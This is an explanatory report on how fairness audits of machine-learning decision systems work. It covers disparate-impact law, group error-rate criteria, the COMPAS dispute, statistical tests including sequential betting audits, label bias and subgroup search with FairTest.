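# Auditing Machine Learning Systems for Fairness: Testing Procedures and What Each Can Detect

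## What a fairness audit tests

A fairness audit tests whether a model that makes or informs decisions about people discriminates by race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and American courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Fairness testing predates these models. Psychometricians were examining the fairness of educational tests in the late 1960s, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues recount in *Fairness Testing* (2023), a survey of 100 papers. Machine learning researchers began studying fairness around 2008, and most of the papers in the survey date from 2019 or later.

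Auditors still disagree about what would show that a model discriminates, partly because the word "discriminates" covers more than one complaint, and partly because a model can discriminate by group without receiving group membership as an input.

### Scores, thresholds and proxies

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which assign each case to a class such as "approve" or "refuse". A classifier usually computes a score first, such as a number between 0 and 1 that estimates an applicant's chance of repaying a loan. The firm then picks a decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, only applicants who score 0.6 or more get the loan. The same scores can produce a large gap between two groups at one threshold and hardly any at another, so auditing the scores alone does not test the decisions.

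A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that a decision should not depend on. One way to stop a model from using a protected attribute is to delete it from the inputs. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and it requires that two people whose remaining inputs are identical get the same output. Any model that never receives the attribute and involves no randomness meets this condition, so the condition may not demand much. Chen and colleagues object that it ignores correlations between the attribute and other variables. An input that carries information about a protected attribute, as a postcode often does, is a proxy for it.

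A small calculation shows how postcode can act as a proxy for group. Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 80% of applicants from group A and 40% of those from group B, regardless of address or income. An engineer then trains a model on those decisions, with postcode as the only input. In a district where 60% of applicants belong to A and the rest to B, the officers approved 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64% of applicants. In a district where 40% belong to A, they approved 56%. The model therefore learns scores of 0.64 and 0.56 for the two districts. With an approval threshold of 0.6, it approves everyone in the first district and refuses everyone in the second.

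In general, for inputs x, a favourable outcome Y = 1 and a protected attribute A,

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | x, A = a) · P(A = a | x).

The attribute appears only on the right side, because the makeup of the people with inputs x still affects the left side, which the model estimates. Deleting the attribute means that members of A who live in the wrong district are now refused as well, but it has not removed the officers' old preference.

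Real proxies are rarely this simple. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi et al., 2019) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that an offender will commit another crime. Its makers used prior arrests, and the arrests of friends and family, as measures of a person's risk. But arrest rates are higher in minority communities partly because police watch them more closely. An arrest count therefore carries information about both a person's conduct and their race, and removing the information about race would also remove some of the information about conduct.

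### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. A manager does this by rejecting a candidate because she is a woman, or by adopting a neutral-looking requirement in order to keep women out. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one protected group more than others without adequate justification. On the traditional reading, it doesn't require discriminatory intent.

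The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The employer had required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded black candidates, though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel opinion hostile to the doctrine, describes the case and the three steps that a claim now follows under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. First, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an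 equally effective alternative with less impact. A measured gap between groups helps only with the first step, and is not enough even for that, because the claimant must also trace the gap to a specific practice.

The four-fifths rule is the usual test of whether a gap is big enough to matter. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In San José State University's *4/5 Rule Example*, an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 50 women. The women's rate is 60%, and four-fifths of that is 48%, so the men's rate of 40% is below the threshold.

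The rule allows exceptions. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. With five applicants in each group, selecting four from one and three from the other breaches the ratio, but changing one applicant's result could make the selection rates equal. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use artificial intelligence.

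In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for effects alone, and that disparate-impact liability should cover only practices likely to reflect discriminatory intent. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. The EEOC plans to rescind its own interpretive part of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, but the National Law Review reported that no final rule had yet appeared.

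The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer advocates at the NCLC, attacks the change. Disparate impact still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and under some states' laws (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). An auditor can measure a gap in approvals for either mortgages or credit cards, but under federal law the same gap may be actionable only for mortgages.

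### The audit as a statistical test

An audit requires a criterion, the condition the model should meet, such as demographic parity (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups). The auditor tests the model on an audit sample of real or constructed cases and computes a statistic from that sample, such as the difference between two approval rates. The audit also requires a tolerance, the largest departure from the criterion that the auditor will accept. The auditor reaches a verdict by comparing the statistic with the tolerance, allowing for chance.

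Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, describe a credit approval system whose regulator permits a gap in approval rates of at most δ. If g is the model's true gap, the auditor has to choose between

H₀: g ≤ δ and H₁: g > δ.

The auditor never observes the gap g, only an estimate of it. A false alarm, or Type I error, occurs when the auditor declares a violation but g is within the tolerance. A miss, or Type II error, occurs when the auditor passes a model whose gap is above the tolerance. Power is the probability that a test detects unfairness of a given size, which equals one minus the probability of a miss.

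If the tolerance δ is zero, almost any model will fail the audit given a large enough sample, since hardly any two groups have exactly equal rates. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, use a positive tolerance to separate unacceptable disparities from those that are merely detectable. They also argue that the right balance of errors depends on the audit's purpose. A regulator about to penalise a firm wants few false alarms. In large samples, their test for that purpose has a false-alarm rate of at most a chosen level, such as 5%, and reaches that level only when the true gap equals the tolerance. A firm looking for early signs of trouble may prefer fewer misses, so they also offer tests that miss less but raise more false alarms when the true gap is near the tolerance.

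An audit's power to detect a violation is easy to overestimate. Suppose a model approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, and the audit tests whether the gap exceeds a tolerance of 5 percentage points, using a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. With 100 people in each group, the usual normal approximation gives a power of about 18%, so the audit would miss this violation more than four times out of five. With 1,000 in each group, the power is about 73%. But if 1,900 of those 2,000 people come from the favoured group and 100 from the other, the power falls to about 26%. Because the smaller group limits the power, *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) recommends planning the size of each subgroup and not just the total.

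A test that starts by assuming a model is fair can reject that assumption but cannot confirm it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes this point in discussing New York City's Local Law 144, which concerns bias audits of hiring tools. A fair model may therefore never satisfy a demand for more data until the result is "statistically significant". (The paper uses "tolerance" for the permitted rate of false alarms; this report uses it only for the permitted gap.) An auditor who wants to certify compliance has to start from the assumption that the gap exceeds δ and look for enough evidence to reject it.

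The audit by Pitsiorlas and colleagues can find either violation or compliance. The auditor queries one case at a time and compares how well each conclusion fits the outputs so far, stopping when one is far enough ahead or the query budget runs out. For models with gaps close to the tolerance, the audit often reached no conclusion within realistic budgets. The stopping points are working thresholds, with no exact guarantee on the error rates.

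Some criteria need much less statistical analysis. One example is a criterion that forbids discriminatory pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute but receive different decisions. If the model is deterministic, finding one such pair proves that it violates the criterion. Failing to find one, even after a thousand attempts, is weak evidence that the model complies, unless the auditor can show that the search covered every possible pair.

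### What an auditor can get at

Which of these tests an auditor can run depends on what they can access. The minimum is a file of decision records showing who applied, the model's decision and sometimes what happened afterwards. Tang and colleagues need only held-out records of this kind. The records must include the protected attribute, even if the model does not use it, so that the auditor can compare groups. The Uniform Guidelines therefore instruct employers to keep records of selection by sex, race and ethnic group.

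An auditor with query access can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot see inside the model. The great advantage over records is that the auditor can invent applicants, including pairs that would never appear in a file. The system may return only the decision, or also the score or the logit, which is the unbounded number that the model converts into a score. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that scores and logits could greatly reduce the number of queries for some criteria, though not reliably near the tolerance. However, tests on scores compare group averages, which can match even when approval rates differ. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group score 0.1 and half 0.9, the averages are identical, but a threshold of 0.6 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second.

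With gradients, the auditor can also see how quickly the score changes when each input changes slightly, and use this to search for cases near the decision threshold. Access to the full model and its training data allows the most thorough audit. The auditor can then read the parameters, try to prove that a fairness property holds for every possible input, and check whether the past decisions the model learned from were skewed.

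### A lender with two postcodes

The test case for every kind of audit is one invented lender, with 100 applicants in group A and 100 in group B. Sixty of the applicants in A and 40 of those in B live in the north, and the rest live in the south. Within each group, half the applicants in each area have a high income and half a low one. The lender's model receives income and postcode but not group. It approves everyone in the north and nobody else.

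| | North, high income | North, low income | South, high income | South, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in group A | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Applicants in group B | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Decision | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |

Postcode is a weak proxy here, since learning that an applicant lives in the north raises the chance that they belong to A from 50% to 60%. The same rule, and the same table, could result from the records of biased loan officers like those described earlier or from a history in which northern borrowers of both groups repaid more often.

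Auditors look for different kinds of evidence that a system, such as a lender's model for approving loans, discriminates. Some compare approval rates or error rates between groups. Others search combinations of characteristics, because tolerable averages can hide a badly treated subgroup. To test individual fairness, auditors look for pairs of applicants who are similar for the purpose of the loan but get different results. The narrower attribute-flip test changes only the protected attribute in the input and checks whether the decision changes. Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model to estimate what would have happened to the same applicant in the other group, once everything that depends on group had changed too. FlipTest matches each member of one group with a counterpart in the other and examines the people whose decisions differ from their counterparts'. Auditors of language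 models, which take text rather than columns of data, change a name or another signal of group in an otherwise identical request and compare the answers. Fairness toolkits compute many criteria at once and leave the user to decide which matter.

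## Comparing groups: selection rates and error rates

An auditor who has a lender's decisions and each applicant's group can compare approval rates without inspecting the model or deciding which applicants are similar. The comparison also supplies evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. Anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation and catch mistakes.

### Approval rates

Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in every group. If D = 1 means that the model approves an applicant, and A is the protected attribute, then for any two groups a and b

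P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).

The invented lender approves 60 of its 100 applicants from group A and 40 of its 100 from group B. The gap is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 0.67, so the lender fails the four-fifths rule.

To allow for chance, the auditor can put a 95% confidence interval around the gap. With approval rates p₁ and p₂ and group sizes n₁ and n₂, the usual interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

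For the lender, this gives about 6 to 34 points. A smaller bank that approved 12 of 20 applicants from one group and 8 of 20 from the other would have the same rates and the same ratio, but its interval would run from about −10 to 50 points. That interval includes zero, so chance could easily account for the gap. The calculation treats the applicants as a sample of the people the model will judge in the future. If the complaint is only about the lender's 200 applicants, sampling error doesn't apply, because the lender approved 20 more people from group A than from the other group.

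### Error rates and predictive values

Approval rates take no account of who would have repaid. Let Y = 1 for an applicant who repays, or would repay if given the loan. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that good borrowers have the same chance of approval in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

Equalized odds adds equal false positive rates, so that bad borrowers also have the same chance of approval:

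P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

Predictive parity starts from the decision instead. Of the people whom the model approves, the same share must repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b).

Calibration makes a similar demand of the scores. For every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b).

A stricter version requires both sides to equal s, so that 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 repay, whichever group they belong to.

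All of these except demographic parity need outcomes, and the lender has outcomes only for the people it approved. It lent nothing in the south, so nobody knows which southerners would have repaid. Suppose that every high-income applicant would repay and no low-income applicant would, or that every northerner would repay and no southerner would. The lender's decisions are the same in both cases, but the audit's results differ.

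| Rate (group A / group B) | If income determines repayment | If area determines repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |
| True positive rate | 60% / 40% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate | 60% / 40% | 0% / 0% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

If income determines repayment, the lender violates equalized odds but satisfies predictive parity. If area does, it violates only demographic parity.

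Training a model to meet one fairness criterion can also leave a large gap in another. Pitsiorlas and colleagues audited models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. On Adult, a standard census dataset, one that they had trained for demographic parity gave men and women favourable predictions at rates only 0.4 percentage points apart, but its true positive rates for the two groups differed by 32 percentage points.

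Error rates are also harder to audit, because each one is calculated from only part of the sample. Pitsiorlas and colleagues ran their sequential audit, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, on two models whose true positive rates differed between groups by about 8 points. The audit ended without a verdict in 80% of runs on one model and 70% on the other. A test that used all 3,362 available people with high incomes gave the right answer every time.

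### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known group comparison is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016. The reporters used a public records request to get COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later arrests. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk". The positive prediction is therefore the unfavourable one, and a false positive is a person with a higher-risk score who was not rearrested.

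| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been scored as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score was equally predictive for both races. It argued that unbiased scoring produces unequal error rates when the groups have different distributions of risk. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. When rearrest rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot have the same predictive values, false positive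 rate and false negative rate for both groups.

ProPublica accepted part of this but replied, citing the statistician Andrew Gelman, that a score could be unbiased from the sentencing judge's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's. In the same reply, ProPublica confused the two quantities in dispute. It said that the score had misclassified 45% of higher-risk black defendants and 23% of higher-risk white defendants. Those figures are false positive rates, the shares of defendants not rearrested who had received higher-risk scores. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not rearrested, so the score did slightly worse for white defendants on the quantity ProPublica described.

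Neither sampling error nor corrected data settles the argument for either side. The interval formula above gives a gap of 18 to 25 points in false positive rates and about zero to 8 points in predictive values. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing error had left too many reoffenders in the two-year dataset. Correcting it lowered the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2% and changed the predictive values, but made little difference to the error rates. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so extra reoffenders don't affect it. The correction was possible only because outsiders could rework the data.

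I think ProPublica and Northpointe each had a valid statistic. ProPublica's shows who is affected by the mistakes, and Northpointe's shows what a judge can infer from a score. Neither shows whether race caused a defendant's score, which would require a causal model.

### Testing a gap against chance

A permutation test uses shuffling instead of the interval formula. The auditor keeps the lender's 200 decisions, shuffles the group labels among the applicants thousands of times, and recomputes the gap after each shuffle. If approval had nothing to do with group, the real gap should look like the shuffled ones. About 0.7% of shuffles produce a gap of 20 points or more in either direction for the lender, compared with about 34% for the smaller bank. This share is the p-value. An auditor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate rejects the hypothesis that approval is unrelated to group when the p-value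 is below 5%.

Equalized odds involves two gaps at once. To test them together, Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, measured how far the applicants would have to move for the model's decisions to satisfy the criterion. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. For each of N applicants, the auditor first finds dᵢ, the smallest change in inputs that would reverse the decision. The auditor then chooses a share pᵢ of each applicant's weight, between 0 and 1, to push across the decision boundary, so as to minimise

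(1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ dᵢ

while closing every gap that the criterion forbids. Nobody may change group or outcome. The cheapest solution moves people who were close to the boundary already, so it also shows the auditor which borderline cases account for the gap.

For the lender, each reversed decision changes one group's approval rate by one point. Closing the 20-point gap therefore takes 20 reversals, which could be done by moving 20 of group B's refused applicants to the north. If each move counts as 1, the minimum is 20/200 = 0.1.

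The test statistic is N times this minimum. For a fair model in a large sample, it follows a scaled chi-squared distribution if there is one gap, or the distribution of a sum of two scaled chi-squared variables if there are two. The auditor rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair if the statistic is above the 95th percentile of that distribution. The theory assumes that some applicants lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, as they would if decisions depended on exact income. It doesn't cover the lender, whose applicants would each need a different postcode to get a different decision. The auditor also needs each applicant's distance from the boundary. A formula gives these distances for linear models, but a file of decisions doesn't contain them.

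Si and colleagues compared their projection test with Welch's test, a standard way to compare two averages. They split each of three datasets at random 1,000 times, trained an ordinary classifier and one designed for fairness, and tested both for equal opportunity. On COMPAS data, the projection test rejected the ordinary classifier in every split and the fairer one in 16.6% of splits, compared with 100% and 16.1% for Welch's test. On the other two datasets, Welch's test rejected both classifiers slightly more often. The two tests therefore gave similar results for a single gap. We can't tell from these figures which was right more often, because the true gaps were unknown. The projection test's advantage is that it also works for equalized odds, where Welch's test does not apply.

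The same researchers found another reason to test decisions rather than probabilities. Shrinking a model's coefficients pulls all its probabilities towards 0.5, so the groups' average probabilities move closer together and the model can look fair. But a probability of 0.51 is still above a threshold of 0.5, so the same people get approved. Their test, which uses decisions, still rejected such models.

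Some models predict a quantity, such as a salary or an exam grade, and have no approval rate to compare. For these, Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, extended the projection test to criteria such as equal average predictions or equal average errors. In the simplest case, a linear model tested for equal averages, their statistic reduces to

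T = q₀q₁Δ² / ‖ρ‖²,

where Δ is the gap in average predictions, q₀ and q₁ are the groups' shares of the sample, and ρ is the model's list of coefficients. Here too the projection comes down to comparing two averages.

In simulations with such a model, the test passed fair models more often than a permutation test did, and took 2.66 seconds on average, compared with 35.92. The permutation test was slightly better at detecting unfairness in small samples. Li and colleagues then predicted the final grades of Portuguese secondary school students with six kinds of model. None showed a significant gap between girls and boys in mathematics, but all six did in Portuguese. One of those gaps was 0.07 of a mark on a 20-point scale, with a p-value of 0.01. Few people would call that unfair, and a tolerance of a tenth of a mark would have excluded it. Because the criterion does not use the students' actual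 grades, the test cannot distinguish a model that favours girls from one that correctly predicts they will do better.

### Stopping early

The tests so far assume a fixed sample, but a live system keeps producing decisions. Running an ordinary test on each month's applicants until one result is significant makes a false alarm likely. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a perfectly fair model is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 independent tests.

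Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solved this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. An imaginary sceptic starts with a wealth of 1. In each round she bets on the decisions for one applicant from each group, before seeing them. If those decisions are D₀ and D₁, and λ is the size and direction of her bet, her wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(D₀ − D₁).

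Suppose the auditor bets 40% of her wealth on group A against the lender. If the model approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B, her wealth grows by 40%. If the reverse happens, it falls by 40%, and if both get the same decision, it doesn't change. If the approval rates are equal, she is equally likely to win or lose, so her expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. She can therefore check after every pair and declare a violation as soon as her wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

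Against the lender, she wins 36% of rounds and loses 16%. Her wealth typically grows by about 4% a round, reaching 20 after roughly 76 pairs. In a real audit she would not know the best bet in advance. The published method starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it using past rounds, never staking more than half her wealth. The expected number of rounds is at most of the order of

(1/Δ²) log(1/(αΔ²)),

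where Δ is the true gap, so halving the gap makes the audit at least four times longer by this bound. With a tolerance of δ, the excess Δ − δ takes the place of Δ, which is why gaps just above the tolerance are so slow to detect.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data. Uncorrected permutation tests raised far too many false alarms. In the few cases where they stopped sooner than betting, they did so by wrongly rejecting fair models around half the time or more. Halving the permitted false-alarm rate with each new batch solved that problem but made the tests slower than betting. Betting also kept its guarantee when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, but it can miss a gap that opens briefly and closes again. To test for equal opportunity, the auditor must also wait to learn who repaid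 their loans, which can take years.

### What the rates leave out

Group averages can hide unfair decisions that cancel out. Suppose groups A and B each have 50 high-income and 50 low-income applicants, and a lender approves only the high-income applicants in A and the low-income applicants in B. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so the lender satisfies demographic parity even though it refuses every high-income applicant in B. Comparing true positive rates would expose this if income predicts repayment, but those rates are also averages. Suppose instead that half of B's good borrowers are women, and the lender approves all of those women and none of the men, while approving a random half of the good borrowers in A. The true positive rate is 50% in both groups, so an auditor would have to search through subgroups to find the disparity in B.

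A gap in rates also doesn't show what caused it. Auditors often respond by comparing people who match on some legitimate factor. If the auditor compares only applicants with high incomes, the lender still approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, but if the auditor compares only northerners, or only southerners, the gap disappears. The result therefore depends on which factor the auditor chooses. The parties would disagree about whether postcode is a legitimate factor, and statistics cannot settle that question.

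ProPublica made a comparison of this kind with a regression that controlled for age, sex, prior offences, type of charge and later rearrest. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher-risk score. For a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest, the coefficients imply about a 26% chance of a higher-risk score if he is black and 18% if he is white. The regression rules out some innocent explanations for the gap, but only those that the listed variables capture.

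The hardest problem for error rates is that the recorded outcome may be biased. ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests. If police are more likely to catch black offenders than white ones, some white defendants in the "not rearrested" rows did reoffend, and both sides' figures are inaccurate.

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a clear case of biased labels in American health care. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. At the same risk score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients because the algorithm predicted the cost of care rather than illness. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients have better access to care and so have higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities. Obermeyer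 and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An error-rate audit could have passed this algorithm because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes, it predicted costs equally well for both groups. Suppose that patients with the same illness cost $9,000 a year in one group and $6,000 in the other, because the second group gets less treatment. A model that predicts both figures without error will rank every patient in the second group below those in the first. The auditor can find the bias only by checking the scores against a measure other than cost, such as the number of chronic conditions, and a lender's or a court's records may contain no comparable measure.

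An auditor who has no better labels can still test how much a decision depends on the existing ones. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) starts with one person's prediction and looks for a few training labels that would have changed it. There are about 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 10,000, which is too many to try, so the method ranks the labels using two signals. The first comes from a linear model, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels and the weights show how much each label matters. The second is how similarly the neural network processes the training example and the person in question. The method then flips the highest-ranked labels, retrains the network and checks whether the prediction changes.

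On four larger datasets, the method changed the predictions for 9% to 22% of the people tested by flipping at most 0.1% of the labels. Flipping labels at random changed 2.5% to 7.5%. On a small German credit dataset, exhaustive search showed that flipping a single label could change the prediction for 38 of 182 people, and the method found all 38. A result like this gives a refused applicant grounds to ask how the lender's staff produced those labels. It does not prove that the labels were biased, because an honest labeling mistake could change the prediction just as easily.

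## Searching for disadvantaged subgroups

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, with 25 men and 25 women in each of groups A and B. Its model approves only the men in group A and the women in group B.

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| Group B | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| Both groups | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

A model can approve groups A and B at equal rates, and men and women at equal rates, while refusing every woman in A and every man in B. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) gave a similar example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and called this pattern "fairness gerrymandering", whether or not it is intentional.

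With two binary attributes, the auditor can look at all four intersections. With more attributes, the number of subgroups grows rapidly. In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) counted about 84,000 subgroups of at least 100 people in a census dataset with 15 features, each subgroup defined by at most five features. When they padded the data to 40 features, the count passed 200 million. An auditor therefore needs a way to search the subgroups and a way to avoid mistaking chance differences for discrimination.

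### False alarms in a long list of tests

If an auditor tests 200 subgroups at the 5% level and the model treats all of them fairly, the auditor should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests, so that each subgroup needs a p-value below 0.00025. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, but the audit loses power. Suppose the model approves half of all applicants but only 35% of a subgroup with 100 members. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects the gap about 92% of the time. At the corrected level, the test detects it about 31% of the time.

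The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k subgroups. With 200 subgroups and α = 10%, an audit that flags 20 of them uses a cut-off of 0.01, 20 times the Bonferroni cut-off for the same α. The auditor accepts that up to a tenth of the flags will be false on average.

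Neither correction helps an auditor who searches the data for the worst-looking subgroup and then tests only that one on the same data. The subgroup may look bad only because the auditor picked the most extreme of many. Auditors usually solve this by searching one part of the data and testing on another.

### Growing a tree

FairTest, the tool that Tramèr and colleagues built, works this way. The developer supplies the algorithm's outputs, the protected attributes and some contextual attributes, such as state or age, that can define a subgroup. FairTest splits the records into a training set and a test set and chooses a measure of association between output and protected attribute. For categories, this is the mutual information,

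Σ P(o, s) ln [P(o, s) / (P(o) P(s))],

where the sum runs over outputs o and protected values s. It is zero if the two are independent, and FairTest rescales it so that the maximum is 1.

FairTest then grows a decision tree on the training set. It splits the records on each contextual attribute in turn and measures the association within each part. A split qualifies only if at least one part has a stronger association than the records as a whole. FairTest keeps the qualifying split with the highest average association and repeats this inside each part, stopping at a maximum depth or when a part has fewer than 100 members. In the opening example, assuming there are enough applicants, the association between group and approval is zero overall. Splitting by sex raises it to 1 in both parts, because group fully determines the decision among men and among women.

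Finally, FairTest tests each subgroup on the test set, using the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni. It ranks the subgroups that remain significant by the lower end of the confidence interval for the association, and reports a subgroup only if the association is stronger than in the larger groups that contain it.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a simulation of online pricing by Staples, an office-supply retailer that gave discounts to customers who lived near a rival's store. Nationwide, 6% of lower-income users and 6% of higher-income users got the high price. Among white Californians, 8% of lower-income users and 4% of higher-income users got it, and among black men in New York, 4% and 1% did. The tree produced 224 subgroups, of which 100 passed the corrected test and 21 appeared in the report. In a separate experiment, they planted disparities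 in data on about a million synthetic users. FairTest reliably found strong disparities that affected a few hundred people, and weaker ones in larger subgroups. It often missed weak effects in small subgroups, but reported no false positives.

The developer can also name explanatory attributes, factors that may legitimately account for a gap. Berkeley admitted 32% of women and 48% of men in the test half of a dataset on its 1973 graduate admissions. When FairTest compared applicants within departments, the overall gap was no longer significant, and the only department with a significant gap favoured women. Tramèr and colleagues treat the choice of explanatory attributes as a policy question and assume that the developer is honest.

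The developer chooses each follow-up question after seeing earlier results, so answering it requires fresh test data. FairTest therefore has the developer specify the number of investigations in advance and divides the test data among them. In the Staples simulation, the number of reported subgroups fell from 21 to 13 when the developer planned for three investigations instead of one.

The tree can also stop too soon. Suppose the model in the opening example reverses its rule for applicants over 40, so that among them it approves only the women of A and the men of B. If all eight combinations of group, sex and age are equally common, splitting by sex alone or by age alone shows no association between group and approval. No first split qualifies, so FairTest never reaches the subgroups defined by both sex and age, in which group determines approval.

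### Auditing a whole class of subgroups

Kearns and colleagues wanted a fairness guarantee for every subgroup in a stated class. The class might contain all combinations of protected attributes, or all groups defined by linear threshold rules, which add up weighted attributes and include anyone whose total exceeds a cut-off. It cannot contain every set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies.

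For a subgroup g, let α(g) be its share of the population and β(g) the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. The model satisfies the criterion if

α(g) · β(g) ≤ γ for every g in the class.

In the opening example, the women of A make up a quarter of applicants and their approval rate is 50 points below average, so the product is 0.125. Multiplying by size stops tiny subgroups, whose rates nobody can estimate well, from dominating the audit. But it also permits severe treatment of small minorities. With γ = 0.01, a model that approves half the population could refuse everyone in a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population and still pass the audit.

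Computing time is a harder problem than sample size. With d yes-or-no attributes, the number of records needed to estimate 2ᵈ subgroup statistics grows only in proportion to d. But Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing a class of subgroups is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule in the class that predicts labels somewhat better than chance, even if no rule predicts them perfectly.

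To see the connection, treat the model's decisions as the labels and try to predict them from protected attributes alone. In the opening example, guess "refused" for the women of A and "approved" for everyone else. The guess is right for all 25 women of A and for 50 of the other 75 applicants, or 75% in total. Whenever a model approves half the population, a subgroup gives a rule of this kind with accuracy

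½ + 2 α(g) β(g).

The worst violation therefore gives the most accurate rule, and any rule that beats chance reveals a violation. An algorithm that always found violations quickly could also always solve the learning problem quickly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can do that, even for simple classes such as combinations of attributes or linear threshold rules.

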